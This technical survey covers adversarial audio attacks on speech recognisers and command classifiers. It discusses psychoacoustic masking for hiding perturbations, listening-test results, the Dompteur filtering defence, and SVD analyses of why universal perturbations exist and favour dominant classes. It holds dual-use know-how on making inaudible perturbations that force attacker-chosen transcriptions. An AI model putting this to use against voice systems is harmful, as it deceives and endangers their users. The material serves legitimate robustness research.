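Schönherr and colleagues tested whether people could understand masked recordings and how good the recordings sounded. In the first test, 22 listeners in a soundproofed room typed out what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the attacked versions, and nobody made out the hidden phrases. This shows that the perturbations didn't interfere with the speech, but it doesn't show that they were inaudible.

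In the second test, which measured quality, thirty people rated versions of the same recording from 0 to 100, including the untouched original. The researchers excluded three people who failed the test's checks. Masked versions scored significantly higher than versions made without a hearing limit, but listeners usually rated the original higher than both. One birdsong recording came close to the original, with many ratings above 80. A stricter tolerance made little difference to the scores, possibly because stricter attacks needed more rounds of optimisation and each round could add noise.

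Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a speech recogniser from Google, and made it transcribe all 1,000 test recordings as sentences they had chosen. They then recruited 80 people online for a listening test and excluded three. The masked examples were hard to notice on their own. Listeners reported noise in 23% of them and in 19% of clean recordings, a difference that was not statistically significant. When listeners heard the masked and clean versions together, they could sometimes tell them apart, picking the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

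Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) had less favourable results in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*. They used a more detailed masking model, which treats tones and noise-like sounds separately, and surveyed 25 colleagues and friends through a browser. Participants rated originals as clean 82% of the time and masked examples only 36%.

| Listeners' judgment | Original | Attack without masking | Attack with masking |
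|---|---|---|---|
| Contains noise (Qin and colleagues) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Identical to the original (Qin and colleagues) | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Clean (Ettenhofer and colleagues) | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| Identical to the original (Ettenhofer and colleagues) | 90% | 0% | 44% |

Masking helped in both studies, but by very different amounts. The recognisers, questions and listeners all differed, so the studies don't show which masking method is better. Each person in the smaller survey judged only two clips of each kind, on their own equipment. The survey page also showed a small picture of each sound file, which may have revealed some alterations.

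The size of the perturbation is another possible reason. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' study, the masked attack had an average SNR of 7 dB, compared with 23 dB for the attack without masking. The masked attack therefore had about 37 times as much noise energy relative to the speech, yet listeners ranked it best of four attacks for quality. Ranking these two attacks by SNR would have put them in the wrong order. But hiding a perturbation this strong depends heavily on the masking model, and any error in the model may leave part of the perturbation audible.

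Masking was much less effective when the attack also had to survive playback in a room. In Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms, examples that were only masked never worked. Examples that were both masked and robust to playback produced the target sentence about half the time, but 83% of listeners heard noise in them, compared with 6% for clean audio. In the first study, 19% of listeners heard noise in clean audio, and Qin and colleagues attribute the lower figure here to the contrast with obviously noisy examples. They report a similar problem for images, where attacks need over 16 times as much distortion to work in the physical world.

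*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* describes a more cautious version of masking. Because listeners had detected earlier masked attacks, Schwarzer and colleagues lowered every threshold by 12 dB. They also added temporal masking, which allows some perturbation just after a loud sound, and reduced any component that exceeded the limit. On average, their audio specialists could not reliably detect the resulting attack.

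### Why a universal perturbation has less room

All of these tests used perturbations made for a particular recording. The following argument about universal perturbations is an inference from how masking works, not a published result:

1. The masking threshold depends on the host. In the table above, the threshold at 1,165 Hz is 32 dB during the 60 dB tone and 3 dB without it.
2. An attacker fixes a universal perturbation before knowing the host.
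3. Speakers pause at different times and use different pitches. Across many hosts, each part of the perturbation will therefore sometimes coincide with a frame that is quiet at that frequency.
4. The perturbation is therefore guaranteed to be inaudible only if it stays below the lowest threshold it meets.

For a universal perturbation v, the limit at frequency k in frame t becomes

p_v(t, k) ≤ minimum over all hosts x of θ_x(t, k).

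If one host has the 60 dB tone in a given frame and another has silence, the limit at 1,165 Hz is 3 dB, or about 1/28 of the amplitude that the first host alone could mask. With enough varied hosts, the limit approaches the threshold in quiet almost everywhere. Temporal masking raises the limit during a pause only near the pause's start or end.

This argument is about what an attacker can guarantee. It would show that inaudible universal perturbations are impossible only if any perturbation below the lowest threshold were too weak to fool the model, which is not obvious. Because the features use a logarithm, a faint sound changes them much more in a quiet frame than in a loud one, so a model might respond to a perturbation that nobody can hear.

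Schwarzer and colleagues came closest to testing this. They looked for universal perturbations against programs that remove background noise, and limited them to the lowest of the thresholds computed from several utterances. Every utterance had the same background noise and room, which favoured the attacker because the noise could mask the perturbation. They still concluded that imperceptible universal perturbations "are not yet possible in this domain". Their result supports the further premise for these programs, but a failed search can't prove that no such perturbation exists.

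An attacker can relax the limit by restricting the hosts. If every host is dense music with no pauses, or contains the same steady hum, the lowest masking threshold may be well above the threshold in quiet. *Disappeared Command* (Xu, Zhu and Yang, 2022) reversed the usual order by making the perturbation first and then searching for music to mask it. The perturbation must still be matched to a particular host, so the method loses the main advantage of a universal attack.

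Playback volume can also help the attacker. The threshold in quiet is a physical sound level, but a recording can be played at any volume. Suppose the calculation assumes that the recording's strongest component plays at 96 dB, but the listener plays the recording 30 dB more quietly. A perturbation at 1,165 Hz that the calculation put at 30 dB in a pause then reaches the ear at 0 dB, below the 3 dB threshold for that frequency. Background noise in the room would hide even more. But the attacker usually can't control the volume, and a listener with headphones may turn it up.

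An attacker may also accept a few audible pauses if the aim is only for most people not to notice most of the time. In Vadillo and Santana's study, listeners almost always identified universal perturbations in quiet clips but did little better than chance with loud ones. A universal perturbation can therefore be much less noticeable on average across many recordings than in the worst case. Masking a perturbation in a single recording doesn't guarantee that it is inaudible either, as the listening tests show, but it gives the attacker more room to hide it.

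Some universal attacks do use a masking model. *DUAP* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained one perturbation on 500 speech clips to disrupt speech recognition and make a system misidentify the speaker. Training penalises the perturbation wherever it exceeds the clean recording's masking threshold, but the penalty is soft, so the perturbation can still exceed the threshold if that makes the attack more effective.

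They describe the result as imperceptible, but its SNR is −6.96 dB, which means the perturbation has about five times the energy of the speech. An automated estimate of listeners' quality ratings gave it 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. The two earlier universal attacks on speech recognition in their comparison did worse, with SNRs of −10 and −22 dB. *Whispering Under the Eaves* also criticises one of these, AdvDDoS, for greatly reducing audio quality.

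Universality is probably not the only reason for so much noise. Sun and colleagues wanted one perturbation to attack both speech and speaker recognition and to transfer to other models. They report that universal attacks on speech recognition need much larger perturbations than attacks on speaker recognition. In their comparison, a universal attack on speaker recognition alone reached an SNR of 22 dB. The results are consistent with the masking argument but don't isolate the effect it describes.

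### Texture in photographs

Masking also exists in vision. People notice a change less easily in a textured area, such as grass, than in a smooth one, such as a clear sky. *GreedyFool* (2020) adds patches of the same size and strength to both kinds of area in a photograph, and the patches are easy to see in the smooth areas but difficult to recognise in the textured ones. It measures texture as the standard deviation of the pixel values in a 3 × 3 window, which is near zero in an even sky and high where neighbouring pixels differ a lot.

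Texture can hide a perturbation in an image much as a loud vowel can hide one in a recording. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, concentrated perturbations in complex parts of each image and found significant evidence in a user study that this hid them. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) explains that natural images are mostly smooth over short distances, so magnifying the small differences between pixels in smooth areas can reveal a perturbation and even its pattern. The paper's attack avoids this by making the perturbation follow the smoothness of the image.

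The argument about universal perturbations therefore applies to images too. An attacker who fixes a perturbation in advance can't know which pixels will fall on grass and which on sky, so to stay hidden in every image, the perturbation must be invisible even on smooth areas.

The difference between images and sound is one of degree. In speech, the masking threshold at a single frequency can change by tens of decibels between a vowel and a pause. The image studies show that texture affects how visible a change is, but they don't measure the limit of visibility on a comparable scale, so they don't show how much larger the effect is in sound. The common image limit of 8/255 is the same regardless of texture, so attacks that use it don't get a larger allowance in textured areas that they would lose by becoming universal.

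### Removing what people cannot hear

If attackers hide perturbations in sound that people can't hear, a recogniser could discard that sound before processing the rest. Schönherr and colleagues found that MP3 compression, which does something similar, damaged the attacker's phrase but didn't restore the original transcript. Kaldi, the recogniser they attacked, had not been trained to recognise compressed speech.

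Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore retrained Kaldi on filtered audio. Their system, Dompteur, computes the hearing threshold H for the incoming recording and sets every component at or below H + Φ to zero, where Φ is a safety margin in decibels. It also removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which carry little speech. An attacker can still change what remains, but people should be able to hear the change.

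Ordinary recognisers use inaudible sound. When Eisenhofer and colleagues filtered it out of the speech they gave to the unmodified Kaldi, the word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. Dompteur's error rate was 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech, so it had largely learned to ignore the inaudible sound.

The researchers then attacked Dompteur with full knowledge of its design. They used 50 recordings of about five seconds each and tried to make the system transcribe all of them as the same sentence. The original masked attack never worked, because the filter removed the parts of the sound that it relied on. An adapted attack did work, but it needed more noise as the margin increased:

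| System | Successful attacks | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, masked attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | none succeeded |

The SNR here is averaged over 16-millisecond segments of the successful attacks, so loud words don't dominate it as they would in a whole-clip figure. The paper's headline result, that Dompteur forced attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise, comes from comparing the masked attack on Kaldi with the attack at Φ = 12, where only two attempts succeeded. The result at Φ = 6 is more representative, with about 13 dB more noise and 46 successes.

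Protection raised the word error rate on ordinary speech from 5.55% with only the frequency limits to 7.83% at Φ = 14. All the attacks failed at that setting, but the test covered only these 50 recordings and one target sentence, and Eisenhofer and colleagues note that attacks might succeed with other combinations.

They also asked 355 people online to rate the original recordings and attacks on both systems. The test used speech, music and birdsong, and included the least noisy successful attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 12. Listeners could clearly tell these attacks from the originals and from the masked attacks on Kaldi. Headphone users gave slightly higher ratings than loudspeaker users, but the difference between the attacks remained.

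Eisenhofer and colleagues tested Dompteur only against perturbations made for single recordings. Its filter would probably remove little of a universal perturbation like Sun and colleagues', because most of that perturbation's energy is loud enough to pass through.

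## Whether inputs share vulnerable directions, in pixels, waveforms and spectrograms

Universal perturbations are harder to hide than perturbations made for one recording. Their existence is also surprising, because there is no obvious reason why two photographs should be vulnerable in the same direction in a space of about 150,000 dimensions. Image researchers explain these shared directions by the shape of the decision boundary. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano tested part of this explanation on sound and got different results for the waveform and for the features computed from it.

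### Shared directions in images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reasoned that if the boundaries near different images were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that changes the answer. In d dimensions, that noise is roughly √d times as large as the distance from the image to the boundary, or about 20,000 in ℓ2 norm for ImageNet photographs. Their universal perturbation had a norm of only 2,000, and it changed about 85% of the answers of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The boundaries near different images must therefore have something in common.

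For each of many images, they computed the smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier. This perturbation meets the classifier's decision boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows how the boundary is oriented near that image. They scaled each perturbation to length 1 and made them the columns a₁, a₂, …, aₙ of a matrix.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that such columns have most in common. The first singular vector, s₁, is the direction of length 1 along which the columns have the largest components overall. The first singular value, σ₁, measures how large they are:

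σ₁² = (s₁·a₁)² + (s₁·a₂)² + … + (s₁·aₙ)²

The second singular vector is the best direction at right angles to the first, the third is the best at right angles to both, and so on. For example, the perturbations (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) have singular values √(1 + 0.64 + 0.64) ≈ 1.51, √(0.36 + 0.36) ≈ 0.85, and 0. The last is zero because all three perturbations lie in a plane. If they pointed along three separate axes, every singular value would be 1.

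The singular values of CaffeNet's perturbations fell quickly, whereas those of unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space fall slowly because the vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. Most of the perturbations therefore lie near a low-dimensional subspace spanned by the leading singular vectors.

A short calculation shows why this makes universal perturbations possible. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat, and n is the direction of the shortest path to it. Adding a perturbation v moves the image across the boundary if the component of v along n is longer than the distance to the boundary. For a random v of length L in d dimensions, this component is typically about L/√d, but if v and n both lie in a subspace of m dimensions, it is about L/√m. With d = 150,528 and m = 100, these values are L/388 and L/10, so a random vector from the subspace typically moves the image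 almost forty times as far along the shortest path, either towards the boundary or away from it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether images share vulnerable directions by using a random vector from the subspace of the first 100 singular vectors. At a norm of 2,000, this vector fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of images not used for the SVD, compared with 10% for random vectors of the same norm from the whole input space. Their universal perturbation fools the network on a much larger share of images because the algorithm searches for a good direction instead of picking one at random.

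The subspace would also explain why the algorithm needs so few images. With 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, it found a perturbation that fooled another network, GoogLeNet, on more than 30% of new images. Processing the images in a different order gave a different universal perturbation, nearly at right angles to the first, which is possible only if many directions can fool the network.

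### Curved boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned the flat-boundary argument into a theorem and then showed why it is not enough. If almost all the shortest paths lie in a subspace of m dimensions, the theorem guarantees a universal direction with a length of at most

√(e × m) / δ

in units of the distance to the boundary, where e is about 2.718 and δ is the share of inputs that may escape. With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, this is about 82 times the distance. For deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes, so the guarantee allows large perturbations and can't account for the small ones that researchers actually find.

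The theorem also guarantees only that either v or −v fools the classifier on each image. If one flat boundary separates two classes, v pushes one class across it and the other further away. If the two classes have equal numbers of images, a single vector can fool the classifier on only half the images.

Curvature helps with both problems. Suppose the boundary is one unit away from an image and positively curved, meaning that it bends around the image, like part of a circle with a radius of 50. A perturbation at right angles to the shortest path reaches this boundary after √(2 × 50 − 1) ≈ 10 units, and so does one in the opposite direction. Neither would ever reach a flat boundary, because they would run parallel to it.

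The second theorem in the paper assumes that many images share a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary is positively curved in most directions. A universal perturbation then exists with a length of at most

√(2 × ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

where κ is the curvature, again with the distance to the boundary as the unit. More curvature means a smaller perturbation. The theorem doesn't require the shortest paths themselves to have anything in common, and its proof predicts that random vectors from the subspace will work.

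They tested the prediction on LeNet, a small network, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. From 100 images, they calculated the directions in which the boundary curved most on average. The boundary was also positively curved along these directions for 1,000 other images. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of unseen images. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to reach about the same rate, and vectors from the subspace of shortest paths did not reach it. The original algorithm's perturbations also lie along strongly curved directions, although the algorithm does not use curvature to find them. Different networks partly share the curved subspace, and the paper gives this as the reason universal perturbations transfer between networks.

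Curvature would also explain why retraining helps little. In their first paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network further on images with universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for it. The fooling rate fell only from 94% to 76%, and repeating the procedure didn't lower it further. Retraining may have made the network less vulnerable in some directions, but the subspace contains many others.

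Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that image networks use these vulnerable directions to tell classes apart. They moved images along the most strongly curved directions and measured how the class scores changed. In one network, either adding or subtracting a faint diamond-striped pattern caused an image of a deer to be classified as a frog, and the pattern had the same effect on almost any other image. They conclude that a network would lose accuracy if it ignored these directions.

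If they are right, the shared directions should appear in whatever representation the network uses to separate the classes. An image classifier takes pixels as input, but most audio models take a spectrogram or MFCCs, so their shared directions may not appear in the waveform.

### The same test on spoken commands

Vadillo and colleagues applied the SVD test to their twelve-class command classifier. The network is small, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it classifies 85.5% of unseen clips correctly. They made the perturbations with DeepFool, the algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used for images. DeepFool treats the boundaries near an input as flat and estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class j as

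|fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x)| / ‖∇fⱼ(x) − ∇fᵢ(x)‖

Here i is the current class, f is the network's score for a class, and the gradient ∇f gives the direction in which the score rises fastest and how steeply. The algorithm moves the input towards the nearest boundary, recalculates, and repeats until the predicted class changes.

DeepFool perturbed the waveform, although this network receives MFCCs. Vadillo and colleagues could therefore express every perturbation in three ways: as the change to the 16,000 samples, to the spectrogram, and to the MFCCs. They calculated the last two by subtracting the clean clip's values from the perturbed clip's. They then scaled every change to length 1 and ran a separate SVD on each representation.

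They also ran the SVD on two kinds of random data. One was noise added to the waveform, then converted the same way as the speech. The other was random numbers placed directly in a spectrogram or MFCC table.

To compare how fast the singular values fell, they rescaled both axes of each plot to run from 0 to 1 and fitted the curve y = a × e^(−βx) + c. If the decay factor β is below 1, the curve is almost straight. A large β means that a few singular vectors account for most of the data.

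| Representation | Adversarial perturbations | Noise added to the waveform | Random numbers placed in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | almost linear | almost linear | not applicable |
| Spectrogram | exponential | exponential | almost linear |
| MFCCs | exponential, β ≈ 7.6 | exponential, β ≈ 1,000 | almost linear |

In the waveform, the adversarial perturbations had no more in common than random noise did. But fewer than about 150 singular vectors captured most of the information in the MFCCs, which have 3,960 dimensions. Vadillo and colleagues conclude that informative patterns are visible only in the frequency domain, and suggest that this may be a fundamental difference between audio and images.

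### Fast decay is not enough

The right-hand half of the table shows that singular values in the MFCCs fall even faster for noise added to the waveform than for the adversarial perturbations. This noise has nothing to do with the network's decision boundary, so the conversion to MFCCs alone can evidently produce fast decay. Fast decay in the MFCCs therefore doesn't by itself show that inputs share vulnerable directions.

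The logarithm is a likely reason, because it makes noise change quiet frequency bands far more than loud ones. Noise therefore changes most clips in a similar way, by raising their quiet bands. A change shared by many clips appears in the SVD as one strong direction, whether or not it affects the network's output.

The conversion must affect the adversarial perturbations too. Let the matrix J contain the rate at which each MFCC changes with each waveform sample, and let n be the direction of the shortest path to the boundary in MFCC space. To first order, the smallest waveform perturbation that reaches the boundary points along Jᵀn. It changes the MFCCs in the direction JJᵀn, which generally differs from n because multiplying by JJᵀ gives more weight to MFCC changes that need only small waveform changes. The columns of the SVD matrix are therefore the shortest paths to the boundary for pixels,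 but distorted versions of those paths for MFCCs, and some of what the MFCC columns have in common may come from the conversion.

Because the decay of the singular values might be uninformative, Vadillo and colleagues also tested whether the singular vectors fool the network. They mixed the first 10, 50, 100, 200 or 500 vectors with random weights, making 100 mixtures for each number of vectors. They then scaled the mixtures to various sizes and added them to the MFCCs of test clips. An ℓ2 norm of 100 is a useful reference because it is about the median change that their ten real universal perturbations made to the MFCCs.

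| Change to the MFCCs, at norm 100 | SVD of adversarial perturbations | SVD of waveform noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of up to 100 leading vectors | about 48% fooled | about 17% fooled |
| Mixtures of 500 vectors | about 18% fooled | not stated |
| Single vectors, average of the first 50 | 56.3% fooled | 18.7% fooled |

This comparison is much better evidence than the decay. Both sets of vectors went through the same conversion, and the tests used the same size of change, so the difference in fooling rates must come from the adversarial perturbations, which depend on the network's boundary. When the leading vectors from these perturbations fooled the network, it also put most of the misclassified clips into the same one or two wrong classes.

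The drop to 18% with 500 vectors is roughly what we would expect if only the first 50 to 100 matter. The mixture has a fixed total length, so each vector contributes less as more are added. In an even mixture with norm 100, the combined contribution of the first 50 vectors has a norm of about 71 when there are 100 vectors, but only about 32 when there are 500.

The random mixtures were not very varied, because Vadillo and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between 0 and 1, so no weight was negative. For a large number of vectors, the cosine of the angle between two such mixtures is about (1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75, so they are only about 41 degrees apart. Weights centred on zero would have put them nearly at right angles. The 100 mixtures therefore sampled a narrow part of the subspace, which depended on the arbitrary sign that the SVD software gives each singular vector. The tests of single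 vectors don't have this problem and gave a higher fooling rate, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the mixtures.

### From MFCC vectors back to sounds

A more serious limitation is that these tests added the vectors to the MFCC table after the conversion, without changing the sound itself. It may be impossible to shift a particular clip's MFCCs by exactly that vector with a small change to the waveform. Even if it is possible, the next clip will probably need a different change. A universal direction in MFCC space is therefore not the same as a universal perturbation that an attacker could play or add to a file.

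Changing the MFCCs directly seems to be easier than finding one sound that changes them in the right way for every clip. The ten universal perturbations that Vadillo and colleagues made in the waveform had fooling rates between 30% and 46%, with an average of 38%. The first 50 singular vectors, used one at a time, averaged 56%, although the universal perturbations typically moved the MFCCs about as far.

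The audio experiment also covers only one small network and one dataset of one-second words. It tests the first part of the image theory, about shared shortest paths, but not the part about curvature, which was the better explanation on images. Vadillo and colleagues list curvature as future work.

The near-linear decay in the waveform needs the same caution as the fast decay in the MFCCs. Vadillo and colleagues didn't test whether the leading waveform vectors fool the network, and a universal direction can exist without showing up in the singular values. Suppose there are 1,000 perturbations of length 1 in the 16,000 waveform dimensions, and each has a component of only 0.02 along a common direction. Their combined contribution in that direction is √(1,000 × 0.02²) ≈ 0.63, which wouldn't stand out because unrelated perturbations would have singular values of around 1. Yet if the boundaries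 were flat, a perturbation along the common direction would cross every one of them at 50 times the distance to the boundary, compared with √16,000 ≈ 126 times for random noise. The clips may therefore still share a vulnerable direction, even though the slow decay means that no small set of waveform vectors summarises the perturbations.

### Why waveforms may hide the pattern

No experiment has confirmed the following explanation, which is inferred from how the conversion works. The Fourier transform gives each frequency in a frame a strength and a phase, the point in its cycle where the wave starts. The spectrogram keeps the strength and discards the phase. But the phase still determines what happens when an attacker adds another sound at the same frequency.

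Let X be the recording's component at one frequency and D the perturbation's, each with its own phase. If D is much weaker than X, the strength of the sum is approximately

|X + D| ≈ |X| + |D| × cos(phase difference)

With |X| = 1 and |D| = 0.1, there are three instructive cases:

| Phase of the perturbation relative to the recording | Strength of the sum |
|---|---|
| In phase | 1.1 |
| At right angles (a quarter of a cycle apart) | about 1.005 |
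| Opposed (half a cycle apart) | 0.9 |

The same perturbation can therefore strengthen a frequency in one recording, weaken it in another and leave it almost unchanged in a third. The attacker needs a different waveform for each recording to strengthen that frequency in all of them.

Small differences in timing are enough to cause this. At 16,000 samples per second, one cycle of a 1,000-hertz tone lasts 16 samples. If a speaker records a word twice and the word starts 8 samples, or half a millisecond, later in the second recording, the phase at that frequency is reversed. DeepFool would then find opposite waveforms at 1,000 hertz for the two recordings, even if both waveforms changed the spectrogram in the same way.

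For a single frequency in a single frame, variation in phase would only double the number of directions, because a sine wave and a cosine wave can be combined to give any phase. But the discrete cosine transform makes each MFCC depend on all the frequency bands in its frame, and a singular vector covers many MFCCs in many frames. The phases at all these points vary between recordings, so a single direction in MFCC space can correspond to a very large number of waveform directions, and an SVD of the waveforms would find little in common among them.

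The conversion also reduces 16,000 samples to 3,960 coefficients, so at any input there are at least 12,040 independent waveform directions that have no first-order effect on the coefficients. DeepFool avoids these because moving along them would make the perturbation larger without bringing the input closer to the boundary. But the directions that do affect the coefficients change with the recording's phases. For a given recording, a randomly chosen waveform direction has, on average, no more than about 25% of its energy in those directions, which corresponds to half of its amplitude. That loss is moderate, but the remaining part may also push the features the wrong way, which is a larger problem.

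Photographs don't have this problem, because their pixel values reach the classifier without such a conversion.

Universal waveform perturbations do exist for this classifier, although the argument above might seem to rule them out. The approximation it uses applies only where the recording is louder than the perturbation. In a quiet part of the spectrogram, with |X| = 0.01 and |D| = 0.1, the strength of the sum is between 0.09 and 0.11 whatever the phase. The energy there becomes 81 to 121 times its original value, compared with 0.81 to 1.21 times at the loud point. After the logarithm, the quiet points change a lot, and by almost the same amount for every phase.

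Universal perturbations may therefore work mainly by filling in the quiet parts of the spectrogram, both in pauses and in weak frequency bands during speech. This would fit the listening study by Vadillo and Santana, in which universal perturbations were easiest to hear in the background. But the "silence" clips are the quietest, so their features should change most, yet the universal perturbations fooled the network on only 11% to 18% of them. Perhaps the network still classifies a clip without speech as silence when it has a little more noise. To test whether the quiet parts matter most, researchers could remove the perturbation from the quiet points of each spectrogram and measure how far the fooling rate falls.

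### Networks that read the waveform

Shared directions appear in the input each network receives, which is pixels for image classifiers and MFCCs for the command classifier. Both results would follow if shared directions appear in whatever numbers reach the network's first layer, with no deeper difference between images and sound. Networks that take the raw waveform offer a way to test this.

The phase argument doesn't lead to a firm prediction for these networks, because no fixed formula discards the phase but the first layers may learn to do so. If they learn to measure the strength of each pitch regardless of phase, the shared directions will again be invisible in the waveform and will appear only in deeper layers. If the first layers remain sensitive to phase, the shared directions may be visible in the waveform itself.

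Universal perturbations exist for networks that classify audio directly from the waveform. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) attacked several convolutional networks of this kind that classify environmental sounds or speech. They adapted the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and developed a second method, which minimises the perturbation's sound level plus a penalty for clips that the network still classifies correctly. The second method had success rates above 85.0% for targeted attacks and 83.1% for untargeted ones.

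These rates are much higher than the 38% for the MFCC classifier, but the networks, data and limits on loudness all differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the representation. The method could also produce successful attacks from a single clip. If a perturbation computed on one clip also works on many others, those clips are vulnerable in a common waveform direction. This is weaker evidence than the image result, because one direction that works doesn't show that the smallest perturbations of many clips lie near a small subspace.

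More recent work has applied SVD to a model that reads waveforms, though for a different purpose. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) studies the components that convert speech into a form a language model can process. The attack perturbs one recording at a time to make its internal representations in several speech models differ as much as possible from those of the clean recording. One of these models, HuBERT, reads the waveform.

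Zhang and colleagues looked for directions that different models share, to explain why their attack transfers. Using 30 recordings, they ran an SVD on the gradients and attacked along only the leading shared direction. The word error rate on HuBERT was 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the attack with the shared component removed. A single waveform direction can therefore account for most of an attack's effect on a network that takes waveforms as input. The result doesn't show that different recordings share such directions, which a universal perturbation would require.

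In one control experiment, they shifted the finished perturbation in time and added it back to the recording. The word error rate on HuBERT fell from 193% to 14%, not much higher than the 10% for ordinary noise with the same energy. This large drop fits the phase argument, because a shift changes the phase relative to the speech at nearly every frequency. But the shift also moves the perturbation away from the speech sounds it was designed to alter, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

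Zhang and colleagues also compared HuBERT's representations of clean and attacked speech at each layer. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity was 0.88 at the input embedding but 0.08 at the final layer. A search for shared directions in HuBERT should therefore probably include its internal layers as well as the waveform.

The universal perturbation of Sun and colleagues is less direct evidence. They optimised it on several models at once, including WavLM, which takes waveforms as input, and Whisper, which takes spectrograms, and then tested it on HuBERT. Because they optimised it on both kinds of model together, the result can't show which representation contains the shared directions.

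No published study appears to have run the direct test, which is to compute the smallest perturbation for each of many recordings on a waveform-reading network and run the SVD across them. As with the MFCC classifier, the test would also need random noise for comparison and a measurement of how often the leading vectors fool the network. If a few waveform vectors fooled it on many recordings, the fixed conversion to MFCCs would be the likely cause of Vadillo and colleagues' result. If the waveform perturbations still showed no pattern, the cause might be variation in timing and phase between recordings, which does not depend on the conversion.

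## Why universal perturbations push most inputs into one class

The singular vectors that fooled the command classifier most often also sent most of the misclassified clips into the same one or two classes. Universal perturbations do this to both images and sound, even when the algorithm that makes them has no target class.

### Attractor and dominant classes

Vadillo and colleagues define two terms for this effect. Suppose an attacker adds a universal perturbation v to inputs from class i. Another class, a, is an attractor for class i if the classifier moves at least a share α of those inputs into a:

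P( f(x + v) = a, given that f(x) = i ) ≥ α

If misclassified inputs were spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong classes, each class would get a share of 1/(k − 1), so α has to be higher than that. With twelve classes, the even share is about 9%, and Vadillo and colleagues require at least one third.

A class is dominant if it receives at least a third of all the inputs from other classes. By an alternative definition, it is dominant if it is an attractor for at least a third of the other classes.

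Their results mostly use a looser measure, each class's share of the fooled clips. This share can be high even if the perturbation fools few clips. For example, one of their perturbations fooled the network on only 30.1% of clips, so no class could have received a third of all clips. From here on, "the dominant class" means the wrong class that receives most of the fooled inputs.

### Dominant classes on images

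Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first reported this effect in GoogLeNet. They drew a diagram of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with an arrow from one class to another if a universal perturbation made the network classify most of the first class's images as the second. The diagram split into separate groups of classes, and nearly all the arrows in each group pointed to a single class.

*FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) measured how strong this effect is in nine image networks. The attack makes the features that the network computes just before the class scores as different as possible from those of the original image, without targeting any class. Normally, each class accounts for about 0.1% of predictions. After the attack, the most common class accounted for 35% on AlexNet, 82% on GoogLeNet and 93% on VGG-16 and VGG-19.

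"Brain coral" was the dominant class on GoogLeNet and both VGG networks, while the other six networks each had a different one. All nine networks sort images into the same 1,000 classes, so the dominant class must depend partly on the network or on the perturbation.

### Dominant classes among spoken commands

Vadillo and colleagues made ten universal perturbations for their twelve-class command classifier, using 100 clips per class. Although their algorithm only pushes clips toward the nearest decision boundary, with nine of the ten perturbations the classifier labeled most of the clips that fooled it "left" or "unknown".

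To test whether the effect depended on those two classes, they made ten more perturbations with an algorithm that ignored the boundary with "left" and rejected any step that moved a clip into that class. They made another ten that excluded both "left" and "unknown" in the same way.

| Barred classes | Class that received the most fooled clips | Mean fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | "left" (6), "unknown" (3), "up" (1) | 37.9% |
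| "left" | "unknown" (9), "up" (1) | 34.9% |
| "left" and "unknown" | "up" (7), "right" (2), "go" (1) | 33.8% |

When a class was barred, another became dominant, and the fooling rate fell from 37.9% by only three or four percentage points. Both drops were statistically significant, but the difference between the two restricted settings was not. The network's vulnerability therefore doesn't depend on one badly learned class, although "left" and "unknown" seem to be the easiest for the algorithm to use.

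A dominant class also limits the fooling rate, because a perturbation that pushes clips towards "left" hardly affects clips that are already "left". Vadillo and colleagues suggest that preventing dominant classes could make universal attacks more effective. Their restricted perturbations don't support this, since they still produced dominant classes and fooled fewer clips.

### The volume explanation

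Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant classes occupy large regions of the input space. If one class fills much of the space around natural images, a perturbation is more likely to push an image into that class than into one that fills little of it. They did not test this hypothesis.

Nobody can directly measure the volume of a region in 16,000 dimensions, so Vadillo and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They generated a million random inputs, drawing each value uniformly between −1 and 1, and the network classified all of them as "silence". If volume over the whole space determined the dominant class, that class would have been "silence", but "silence" was never dominant.

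This is good evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but we can infer little from it about the space near real speech. A typical random input has an ℓ2 norm of about √(16,000/3) ≈ 73, while the universal perturbations were limited to 0.1. The random inputs are all loud hiss, far from anything a universal perturbation could produce from a spoken word.

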